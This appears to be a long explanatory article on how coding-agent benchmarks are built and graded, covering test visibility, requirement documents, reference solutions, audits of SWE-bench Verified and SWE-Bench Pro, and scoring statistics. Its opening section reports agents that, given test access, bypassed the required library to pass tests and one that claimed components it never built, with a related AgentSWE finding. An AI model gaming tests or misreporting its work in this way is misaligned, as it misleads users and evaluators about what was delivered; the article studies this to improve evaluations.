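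The graders had 222 tests, which click and type in a browser as a user would. A component has to be on a page to be clicked, so the tests run on a small demo application that is supposed to use the library. Ma and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests but were told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third dropped this warning and some of the advice on how to work. Agents that ran the tests saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

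Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot CLI with two models and ran each combination three times, for 18 runs. They also read the delivered code to check whether the demo used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Claude Opus 4.7: runs that bypassed the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs that bypassed the library |
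|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

The GPT-5.5 run that passed 161 tests never used the tests available to it. The other 11 runs with access each passed at least 221 tests, but in seven of them the agent had written one or more of the four functions directly into the demo. The library contained either an unused version of the same function or no version. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent's closing message listed the library components it claimed to have built.

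To confirm their reading of the code, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column-resizing code in two runs that had each passed all 222 tests. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own copy of that code. In the Claude run, whose demo used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

Access to the tests also changed how the agents checked their work. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access, but none in the six runs with access, even when the library was sound.

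The study covers one task and two agents, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often. The scores from the six runs without access are also less certain, because none of those runs included a demo and Ma and colleagues had to write the code that connected each library to the tests. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports related behaviour on a different task, in which coding agents build other agents. The coding agents fitted their work to the cases they could see and claimed to have finished parts that their own records showed were unfinished.

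FeatureBench's tests import each function from a prescribed path, so an agent could not pass them with a demo alone. But an agent that can see the tests could pass them with code that handles only the inputs they contain. A resolved rate of 63.3% with visible tests is therefore weaker evidence of finished features than the same rate with hidden tests would be.

### Requirements written from the finished code

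In most automatic pipelines, a language model writes some or all of the requirement document after reading the finished code. FeatureBench takes its descriptions from the code's docstrings, and where a function has none, a model writes one. Automating the writing makes it practical to create thousands of tasks, but a description based on a solution tends to contain parts of it.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* illustrates this with a task from Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. The agent must write a function that picks a suitable locale, the setting for language and character encoding. The declaration consists of the function's name, its file and the signature `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`. The full hint is 13 times as long and includes the system command to run, the locales to prefer and the error to raise, so the agent has little left to work out.

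The finished code also does not show which of its behaviours the developers intended. Suppose the original `export_csv` drops empty rows by mistake. A model that describes the code will probably list "skips empty rows" as a requirement. An agent that follows this requirement reproduces the bug, while a careful agent that keeps the rows risks failing. The user's original request might have made the mistake obvious.

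Code rarely records why anyone wanted a feature. Kim and colleagues found that adding this motivation to a feature request raised agents' resolved rates by up to seven percentage points.

Automatically generated text can contradict the task. In FeatureBench's layer-normalisation task, the agent must "integrate with existing Liger kernel optimization framework". The level 2 document includes the same sentence, although at that level the agent is not given the repository and may not view or call its code.

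Zhou and colleagues report that the senior engineer's revisions to the 30 documents barely changed the scores. This suggests that the automatically generated text has few defects serious enough to determine whether a task is solved, though a sample of 30 would show only large effects.

Human authors also leave gaps, though they can at least go back to what the feature was for. *TestJack* (2026) found 29 tasks, out of DeepSWE's 113, in which the request omits some behaviour of the reference solution that most of the models that passed also left out. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) keeps the developers' original request and collects the unstated requirements from records of the project's development, so that graders can check whether a model identifies them.

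### Letting the model ask

Developers usually ask questions when a request is vague, but none of the four versions of the CSV request allows for that. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReqClarifyBench to test the ability to ask such questions. Its 341 tasks call for complete games, small applications and websites, so they are closer to whole-program tasks than to adding features to an existing repository.

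The model starts with a wish that averages 13 tokens. It can question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds and must then write a requirement document. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, plays the user and answers from a full document that averages 2,380 tokens and 193 requirements. It takes one of three roles based on real conversations: an expert who answers precisely, a user who stays vague, or a user whose wishes change along the way.

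A judging model compares the finished document with the full one. It scores each requirement as 1 if the finished document covers it, 0 if it is missing and −1 if the document contradicts it. The average is the alignment score. If a document covers seven of ten requirements, omits two and contradicts one, it scores (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6.

| Model | Questions that settled at least one requirement | Alignment |
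|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 0.727 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.7% | 0.577 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.6% | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.0% | 0.498 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.3% | 0.282 |

Asking questions raised the six models' average alignment from 0.212 to 0.494, and all six did best with the expert user. But the models whose questions scored as most productive wrote the worst documents. Part of the reason is that the score measures success per question, which penalises models that keep asking. With the vague user, GPT-5.6 Sol typically continued for 14 or 15 rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three.

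Questions also directly settled few requirements. With the expert user, GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after two or three rounds, and each question settled 1.4 requirements on average. That is about four requirements out of 193, but its documents had an alignment of 0.842. Most of their content must have come from the model's own assumptions about what such a program needs, perhaps guided by the few answers it received. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had an advantage because the same model played the user.

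Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol write the programs in Codex from three different inputs. The same model had written both kinds of requirement document.

| Type of program | Wish only | Document written without questions | Document written after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small applications | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

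Writing a document first helped even though it added no information from the user, probably because it made the model plan the program before coding. Asking the simulated user questions improved results further for all three types. A real user's answers might help less, because the researchers reconstructed the full documents from materials that include the source benchmarks' grading criteria and test cases. The simulated user could therefore pass on much of what the graders would check.

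ReqClarifyBench can start from a vague request because its graders examine the running program, for example by operating a website or judging a video of a game, instead of calling functions by name. The same approach would work for a CSV export button, but less well for a feature that only other code uses.

Scores from interactive benchmarks also depend on how the simulated user behaves. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tests models in long, user-led coding sessions, compared its own simulated user with a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral user and 22.7% with the benchmark's own, while Kimi K2.6 went from 13.3% to 14.7%. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both worked with the same simulated user.

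## Grading with hidden tests and a reference solution

Benchmarks usually use hidden tests to judge whether an agent has met the requirements, however much the requirement document reveals. Benchmark builders check those tests against a single program, the reference solution. Tests that the reference solution passes can still reject another program that meets the requirements, or accept one that doesn't.

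### What a reference solution can establish

A reference solution proves that the task is solvable if it passes every test in the benchmark's own environment. Passing rules out tests that contradict each other and missing libraries that would make the task impossible.

The reference solution also lets the builders check the tests by running them with and without it. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), which covers apps for the OpenHarmony operating system, discards any test that gives the same result either way, and at least two people must approve each remaining test.

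When a task adds a feature, a test's failure on the old code is weak evidence that the test checks anything. A test that imports `export_csv` fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test never calls it. Benchmark builders can find such tests by adding an empty `export_csv` and seeing which tests now pass.

Finally, the reference solution supplies expected outputs for new tests. EvalPlus used HumanEval's reference solutions this way, which works when each input has only one correct output. But a feature can have many correct outputs. Two correct CSV exporters may differ in their line endings and error messages, and a test generated from one may fail the other because of these differences.

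A reference solution can also share an error with its tests. One SWE-Bench Pro task comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers first implemented the condition "is not one of" exactly like "is one of" and corrected it later, but the benchmark uses the earlier tests. For the value 3 and the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]`, the condition should be true, but the test expects false, so an agent that implements the condition correctly fails.

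### Tested, required and reference behaviour

*TestJack* gives a compact way to describe what can go wrong, based on three sets of behaviour. $\mathcal{B}(T)$ is the behaviour that the tests check. $\mathcal{B}(P)$ is the behaviour that the prompt requires, whether it states it or clearly implies it. $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the behaviour of the reference solution, or gold patch. In a well-formed task, each set lies inside the next:

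$$\mathcal{B}(T) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G)$$

The tests then check only required behaviour, and the reference solution does everything required, along with some things that nobody asked for.

Tests that check behaviour outside $\mathcal{B}(P)$ are overly strict and can reject correct work. Tests have low coverage if they leave part of $\mathcal{B}(P)$ unchecked, which means they can accept incomplete work. This can happen even when a task satisfies the formula, because $\mathcal{B}(T)$ may be much smaller than $\mathcal{B}(P)$.

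Suppose the requirement for CSV export is that every cell must reach the spreadsheet unchanged:

| Behaviour | Required | In the reference solution | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles a comma inside a cell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct grading |
| Handles a quotation mark inside a cell | Yes | Yes | No | An incomplete patch can pass |
| Ends each row with a line feed alone | No | Yes | Yes | A correct patch can fail |
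| Writes to a temporary file first | No | Yes | No | No effect on grading |
| Handles a line break inside a cell | Yes | No | No | An incomplete patch can pass, and the reference solution would fail a new test for this |

The formula doesn't hold for the last row because the reference solution doesn't meet every requirement. If the builders tried to add the missing test, the reference solution would fail it, and an automatic pipeline would probably discard the test as faulty.

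### Correct work that fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

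In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One of these tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool for drawing class diagrams that comes with the code checker Pylint. A user had asked for the diagrams to include Python's type hints, which indicate what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this feature wrote a new function called `get_annotation` for part of the work. The test file imports this function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the task. If an agent reads the type hints correctly but uses a function with a different name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run.

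Feature tasks are especially prone to this fault because, as *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* points out, the new names may not appear anywhere in the existing code.

Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for functionality that the description left out. One involves SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which finds the numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division by p. The task describes only one issue, that the function misses the root zero in some cases. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, so models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

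The remaining 5.1% had various other faults. In total, 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) were faulty, or about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. This is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Those tasks probably have fewer overly strict tests, since o3 usually passed them, but they may well have low-coverage tests, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, probably helped by memorised details of the solutions.

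OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks grade, so it has some interest in attributing failures to the tests. For outside evidence, Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models each task's description and tests. They asked whether the tests would accept every correct solution that a competent developer might write without seeing them or the original fix, and counted a task as overly strict only if both models answered no. On tasks that human reviewers or earlier results had already classified, this method identified 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, which is consistent with OpenAI's minimum of 16%.

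In one flagged task, Django's date-selection widget crashes when given an enormous year. According to the issue, the widget only needs to stop crashing, but the test passes only if it returns the exact text `0-0-0`. A patch fails if it returns the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates.

### How many rejected patches were correct

A patch that fails an overly strict test may still be wrong. To check this, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks, changing only requirements that the description left open. They then regraded 2,186 patches from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All of these patches had failed the original fail-to-pass tests without breaking existing behaviour, and 61% passed the looser tests.

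Some of these patches were probably wrong, because looser tests also accept more incorrect patches. Aggarwal and Hu checked this by forcing the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

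Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, to each of the 30 submissions and change the rank of 28 of them. These are upper limits on the effect of strict tests, and they apply mainly to bug fixes. Aggarwal and Hu did not regrade any patches for SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

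An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on their descriptions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, Codex-based agents made several passes over each task, inspecting the project, running tests and studying why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the description, tests and reference solution before consulting the filter's analysis.

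The agent review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. As in the February audit, the reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
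| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the description never gave | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The description omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the feature | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

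In one task with a misleading prompt, the agent must write entries from a table of contents as Markdown. The prompt specifies the output down to individual spaces, and its example begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two. An agent can therefore pass only by departing from its instructions.

The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers considered these the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

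An independent audit from February suggests that low coverage may be even more common. The auditor drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and examined them with Claude's help. The random sample avoided OpenAI's reliance on a filter, though much of the judgement again came from a model. The most common grading problem was tests that checked too little. For example, a task from the forum software NodeBB requires that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of the relevant tests supply an email address.

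The auditor suspected that SWE-Bench Pro had accepted any commit that changed a test file. In the NodeBB task, the developers had adapted existing tests to a function's new inputs but had not written a test for the new behaviour. The auditor also found that the requirements added to the task descriptions often included details that no test checks. These details may help an agent design the feature, but the agent is not penalized for ignoring them.

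A second independent auditor reviewed the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly strict tests. This is lower than OpenAI's 30%, as expected from a count that excludes low-coverage tests.

### How a model can score 80.3% with 30% of tasks broken

Models can pass some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that reviewers judged broken. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and no model could score much above 70% if every broken task were impossible. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed and 144 failed. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model would still have passed 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers counted.

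This is partly because low-coverage tests make a task easier. For example, an agent can pass the NodeBB task without allowing registration by invitation alone.

Some correct solutions still pass overly strict tests. If a test requires a function named `get_annotation`, an agent may pick that name because it resembles others in the project. A model may also have memorised the original solution, including names it could not otherwise have known. On average, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolved 31% of the tasks whose tests Aggarwal and Hu flagged as overly strict, compared with 88% of the rest.

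A "broken" task can therefore make a score too high or too low, so subtracting 30 points from an 80.3% score, or dividing it by the share of sound tasks, does not correct it. The gaps between leading models are also hard to interpret, because a model can gain points by guessing a developer's choices more often.

### Incomplete work that passes

Low coverage is harder to notice than excessive strictness, because people tend to investigate failures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a case where Django passes a database password to another program through a setting that must be text, so the patch has to convert the password first. The original test uses only passwords that are already text, so 25 wrong patches that left out the conversion passed.

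*TestJack* presents a system for finding such patches. It bases new tests on the requirements in the prompt and uses the reference solution to check them, since a language model asked to write tests might misunderstand what the program should do. It does not simply compare each patch with the reference solution, because the two might differ only in ways that the requirements allow.

For each passing patch, TestJack's audit agent prepares three copies of the project: one with the patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. It splits the prompt into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It then looks for parts of the patch that the tests never run, code written to satisfy a particular test, and other defects. When it suspects a fault, it writes a test that the patch should fail and the reference solution should pass. A reviewing agent then compares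 the new test with the prompt, without using the reference solution to infer requirements, and rejects the test if it checks for anything the prompt doesn't require. TestJack counts the patch as refuted if it fails at least one approved test.

A task from Navidrome, a music server, shows how much the official tests can miss. The agent had to record the image files belonging to each album, which required a new database column. The only grading test checks that a scan of the music folders finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scanning code but never created the column, so its patch passed even though the server could not store what it found. The patch failed a new test from TestJack that checks for the column, while the reference solution passed. Navidrome's own existing tests would also have caught the error, but the task had no pass-to-pass tests.

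DeepSWE's newly written tests have gaps too. One task adds steps to list slices in ABS, so that a step of −1 goes through a list backwards. The statement `a[::-1] = a` should then reverse the list, turning `[1, 2, 3]` into `[3, 2, 1]`. One patch that passed the tests copied the items one at a time within the same list and overwrote the 3 before copying it to the front, which gives `[1, 2, 1]`. The official tests only assigned values from a separate list, where this problem can't occur.

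Another DeepSWE task required compressed data to be smaller than in an ordinary snapshot. One patch simply cut off the end of the data. The test compared only the lengths, so the patch passed even though the result was no longer a valid compressed file.

TestJack audited 4,487 passing attempts by recent models and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Resolved rate before | Resolved rate after |
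|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

SkillsBench, which gives agents written instructions for specialised work, contributed only 13 tasks, and SWE-Marathon, which consists of very long projects, contributed only two, so their percentages are rough.

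The overall refutation rate of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the passing attempts and 80% of the refuted ones. Without DeepSWE, the rate is 18.6%. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its tests were written to check behaviour thoroughly, but its features are large, and a patch that violates a single requirement counts as refuted. The audit also used the June 2026 version of the benchmark, which Datacurve later revised.

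Refuted patches vary greatly in how wrong they are. The Navidrome patch could not store its data at all. Another task added a store for browser cookies to the web library httpx. Most of the feature worked in one patch for that task, but the patch sent protected cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections as well as HTTPS, and the request allowed only HTTPS.

The "after" column removes credit for incomplete work that passed, but it doesn't restore credit for correct work that failed, because TestJack assumes the official tests check only required behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, the audit lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about six points, while Aggarwal and Hu's regrading would raise other systems' scores by at most 7 to 12 points. The two kinds of error may partly cancel in the average, but they affect different tasks and can favour different models.

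### How far to trust a model as auditor

The audit agent and the reviewing agent are both language models, and TestJack has no set of human judgements for measuring their errors. Running the tests on the reference solution shows that a working program has the behaviour they check for, but not that the prompt required it. The agents judge that by reading the prompt.

Language models often infer requirements that a specification does not contain. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) gave four coding agents written specifications and access to a correct implementation, and had them write checks from the specifications. No agent produced fully faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The false alarms came from checks that asserted more than the specification required. TestJack uses a reviewing agent to remove such checks, but that agent could make the same mistake.

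Comparing TestJack's full audit with a cheaper version gives some idea of the uncertainty in its results. The cheaper version writes extra tests for each task, audits up to three passing attempts in depth, and then runs every test it has gathered on all the other attempts. On the same 2,931 attempts from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, the full audit refuted 1,265 and the cheaper version refuted 1,863. About 916 attempts were refuted by both, so the full audit accepted roughly 950 that failed a test from the cheaper version, and the cheaper version missed about 350 that the full audit refuted.

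TestJack attributes most of the disagreement to unclear prompts. One DeepSWE task adds alerts to Updo, a program that monitors websites. Updo can require a site to pass two checks in a row before it counts as recovered, and it keeps a count of the successful checks. The prompt doesn't say whether the recovery report should show the completed count, 2, or the count after it resets, 0. The reference solution reports 0. All seven passing attempts reported 2 and failed the new test, though either number is reasonable.

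To avoid refuting such patches, TestJack checks what the other models did. If the prompt doesn't state a requirement and more than half of the models usually leave it out, TestJack treats the prompt as unclear and doesn't count the failure. This rule is sensible for the Updo task, but several models can also overlook the same clear implication, possibly because they have learned to skip work that tests rarely check.

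Estimates for SWE-bench Verified show how much the standard matters:

| Source | What counts as a wrong patch | Share of passing patches judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *TestJack* | It fails a new test that the prompt supports and the reference solution passes | 7.6% |
| *SWE-ABS* | It fails tests added for unchecked code and plausible mistakes | About 20% |
| *SWE-Proof* | An auditor can distinguish its behaviour from that of the reference solution | 26.8% |

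*SWE-Proof* (2026) applies the strictest standard because it treats the reference solution as the definition of correct behaviour. This standard is too strict for most features. *TestJack* cites an earlier tool, PatchDiff, which also looked for differences from the reference solution. Human reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as wrong, and they could not reach a verdict on most of the others. The three estimates also come from different sets of patches, so the choice of models explains some of the differences between them.

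Individual findings are more reliable than the percentages because anyone can check them, for example by running the Navidrome test and confirming that the column is missing. The total of 1,545 would be more convincing if engineers had reviewed a random sample of the refuted patches, as they did with the flagged tasks in OpenAI's audit. In that audit, the engineers' labels matched the agents' fault types in 74% of cases, so agents seem useful for finding suspicious tasks but less reliable for deciding what is wrong with them.

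Even a perfect check of a patch's behaviour would not measure the quality of its code, and METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge many patches that pass the tests.

### Checking a new task

Most of these faults are cheaper to find before a benchmark is published than after models have been ranked on it. Someone who adds a feature task can check it as follows:

1. Run the new tests on the old code, then with empty versions of the new functions, and then several times with the reference solution. They should pass only with the reference solution, and they should do so every time. A test that passes with an empty function doesn't check the feature.

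2. List every name, value, order and message that the tests depend on. Mark each one as stated in the requirement document, settled by the existing code, or open. For each open detail, try to describe a reasonable solution that would fail. Aggarwal and Hu had their judging models do this before giving a score. In the CSV task, the line ending is an open detail, so the author should either state it or accept both kinds. *Relic* (2026) puts the principle briefly: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be".

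3. Go through the requirement document in the same way, and find a test that would fail if an agent ignored each statement. TestJack's list for Navidrome has six required behaviours, and the official test checks one. If a requirement has no test, the author should add one or consider whether the requirement is needed.

4. Ask a second developer, who has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution, to build the feature from the requirement document. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has a similar safeguard, in which separate authors write the tests and the reference solution from the same specification. If the second solution meets the requirement and fails a test, the test is too strict or the document is incomplete.

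5. Write several faulty solutions, each with one requirement missing, and confirm that the tests reject all of them. For CSV export, one version could mishandle quotation marks and another could make CSV the default format.

6. Run the project's existing tests for every part that the feature touches, and include the relevant ones as pass-to-pass tests. For Navidrome, this would have exposed the missing column without any new tests.

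7. Have several different agents attempt the task, and read the passing patches as well as the failing ones. Failures help to find strict tests, and passes help to find missing ones. If many agents fail in the same way, check the requirement document before concluding that the task is hard.

8. After any repair, run all the solutions again, including the faulty ones. Aggarwal and Hu required each loosened test to reject the original code, accept the reference solution and accept the patches that had passed before. One of their tests for Pylint met all these conditions but had become too loose. It accepted any absolute file path that named Pylint, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`. A faulty solution that returned this path would have revealed the problem.

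## Running the agents and computing the score

Once the tests are ready, evaluators run an agent on every task and summarize the results as one or two percentages. How they do this can change those percentages by several points, even with the same model and tasks.

### From the container to the verdict

Shayanfar and colleagues distinguish the agent's scaffold from the evaluation harness, the software that prepares each task, launches the agent and checks its work. (Many papers also use "harness" for the scaffold.) On the first level of FeatureBench, a run goes like this:

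1. The evaluation harness starts a container with the project and its libraries, then deletes the feature's code and the fail-to-pass test file.
2. The scaffold sends the model the requirement document and a list of tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.
3. The model replies with a tool call. The scaffold carries it out, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. Each call to the model is one step.
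4. The run ends when the model considers the work finished or reaches a limit. FeatureBench normally allows 500 steps.
5. The harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, resets the project to its starting state and applies the patch there.
6. It puts the hidden test file back, runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and records whether the agent has resolved the task.

Grading starts from a clean copy and applies only the agent's patch. If the agent installs an extra library in its own container, code that uses the library may work there but crash during grading.

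Evaluators also need a rule for runs that go wrong. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, grade runs that reach a limit like any other, but exclude runs ended by an infrastructure fault. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimisation, counts three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 as incorrect because the provider's safety system stopped them. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks would mean 334 successes, so the score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the 23 missing tasks.

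### Resolved rate and passed rate

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ tasks. Task $i$ has $f_i$ fail-to-pass tests, and the agent's patch passes $a_i$ of them. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the patch resolves the task and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{resolved rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad \text{passed rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{a_i}{f_i}$$

An agent that tries to add four features to the report-saving project might get these results:

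| Feature | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Share | Pass-to-pass tests | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV export | 10 of 10 | 100% | All pass | Yes |
| Weekly email | 57 of 60 | 95% | All pass | No |
| Date filter | 4 of 4 | 100% | One fails | No |
| Password protection | 0 of 6 | 0% | All pass | No |

The resolved rate is 1/4, or 25%. The passed rate weights each task equally, so it is (100 + 95 + 100 + 0)/4, or about 74%. Pooling all 80 tests would give 71/80, or about 89%, because three quarters of the tests belong to the weekly email task. The date filter still scores 100% because the passed rate excludes pass-to-pass tests.

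The gap between the two rates depends on the number of tests and on how often they fail together. An agent with an independent 99% chance of passing each of 60 tests would pass them all about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). Real tests share code, so their results are not independent. If the 60 tests formed six groups of ten, and the tests within each group always passed or failed together, the agent would pass them all about 94% of the time (0.99⁶).

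In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 passed an average of 43.3% of the fail-to-pass tests per FeatureBench task and resolved 22 of the 200 tasks (11.0%). It would have resolved about 43% if all the tests within a task had passed or failed together, and almost none if the tests had been independent, each with the same chance of passing. In the 178 tasks it didn't resolve, it passed an average of 36% of the fail-to-pass tests, so on average its failed attempts were far from complete features.

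Agents can also rank differently on the two rates. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands had a higher passed rate than GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex (45.5% vs. 41.7%), but it resolved 21 tasks while GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 25. In SWE-Nexus, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had the highest partial-credit score in Claude Code, 59.7%, but Claude Opus 4.8 resolved more tasks.

The resolved rate better measures how often an agent finishes its tasks. The passed rate is useful for comparing agents that rarely finish, because their resolved rates are all near zero even when some make more progress than others.

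### FeatureBench scores since February 2026

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues added newer models to their leaderboard for FeatureBench's 30-task lite set. The six agents below all used OpenHands.

| Model | Passed rate | Tasks resolved | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.2% | 14 | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8 | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 6 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 6 | 20.0% |
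| GPT-5.4 | 66.2% | 7 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 8 | 26.7% |

The 46.7% is not comparable with February's 11.0%, because the lite set appears to be easier than the full one. Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands resolved 20.0% of the lite set but only 10.5% of the full set. On the lite set, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved six tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 14. Both models passed about 59% of the tests in the tasks they did not resolve, so the gain came from finishing more tasks. However, the tasks Claude Opus 4.7 left unresolved are probably harder than those Claude Opus 4.5 did.

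In *CodeSpec*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in a scaffold they designed, solved 28 of the 200 tasks in the full set, or 14.0%. The best result in February was 12.5%.

All these results probably understate what the strongest agents can do now, because they predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Which differences could be chance

A benchmark's tasks are a small sample of the features someone could have asked for, and another sample would give another score. For a resolved rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ tasks, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

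$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14 of 30 tasks, so its margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.467 × 0.533/30), or 18 percentage points. The table applies the formula to both sizes of FeatureBench.

| Agent | Tasks resolved | Resolved rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 14 of 30 | 46.7% | 29% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 8 of 30 | 26.7% | 11% to 42% |
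| GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex | 25 of 200 | 12.5% | 8% to 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 22 of 200 | 11.0% | 7% to 15% |

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If both are near 30%, one model must lead by about 23 points on 30 tasks, or 9 points on 200, before the interval for the difference excludes zero. GPT-5.1-Codex's 1.5-point lead in the table amounts to three tasks, which is too few to show that it is the better model. Measuring a single score near 30% to within three points would take roughly 900 tasks.

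These calculations treat the two models' results as independent. Models usually attempt the same tasks, so a paired comparison, which counts only the tasks that exactly one model solved, can be more sensitive. Suppose Claude Opus 4.7 solved all eight of GPT-5.5's tasks and six more. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those six tasks, a 6–0 split in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solved just one task that Claude Opus 4.7 missed, the split would be 7–1, and a result at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. A single task can therefore determine whether a 20-point lead on the lite set is significant at the usual 5% level.

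*TensorBench* (2026) has 199 tasks, nearly all of them feature additions to one software framework. Claude 4.7 resolved 129 (64.8%) and Codex 5.5 resolved 117 (58.8%). The unpaired 95% confidence interval for this six-point difference runs from about −4 to +16 points, so the difference could be due to which tasks were sampled. Claude 4.6 resolved only 42.7%, and the 22-point improvement from Claude 4.6 to 4.7 is far too large to explain that way.

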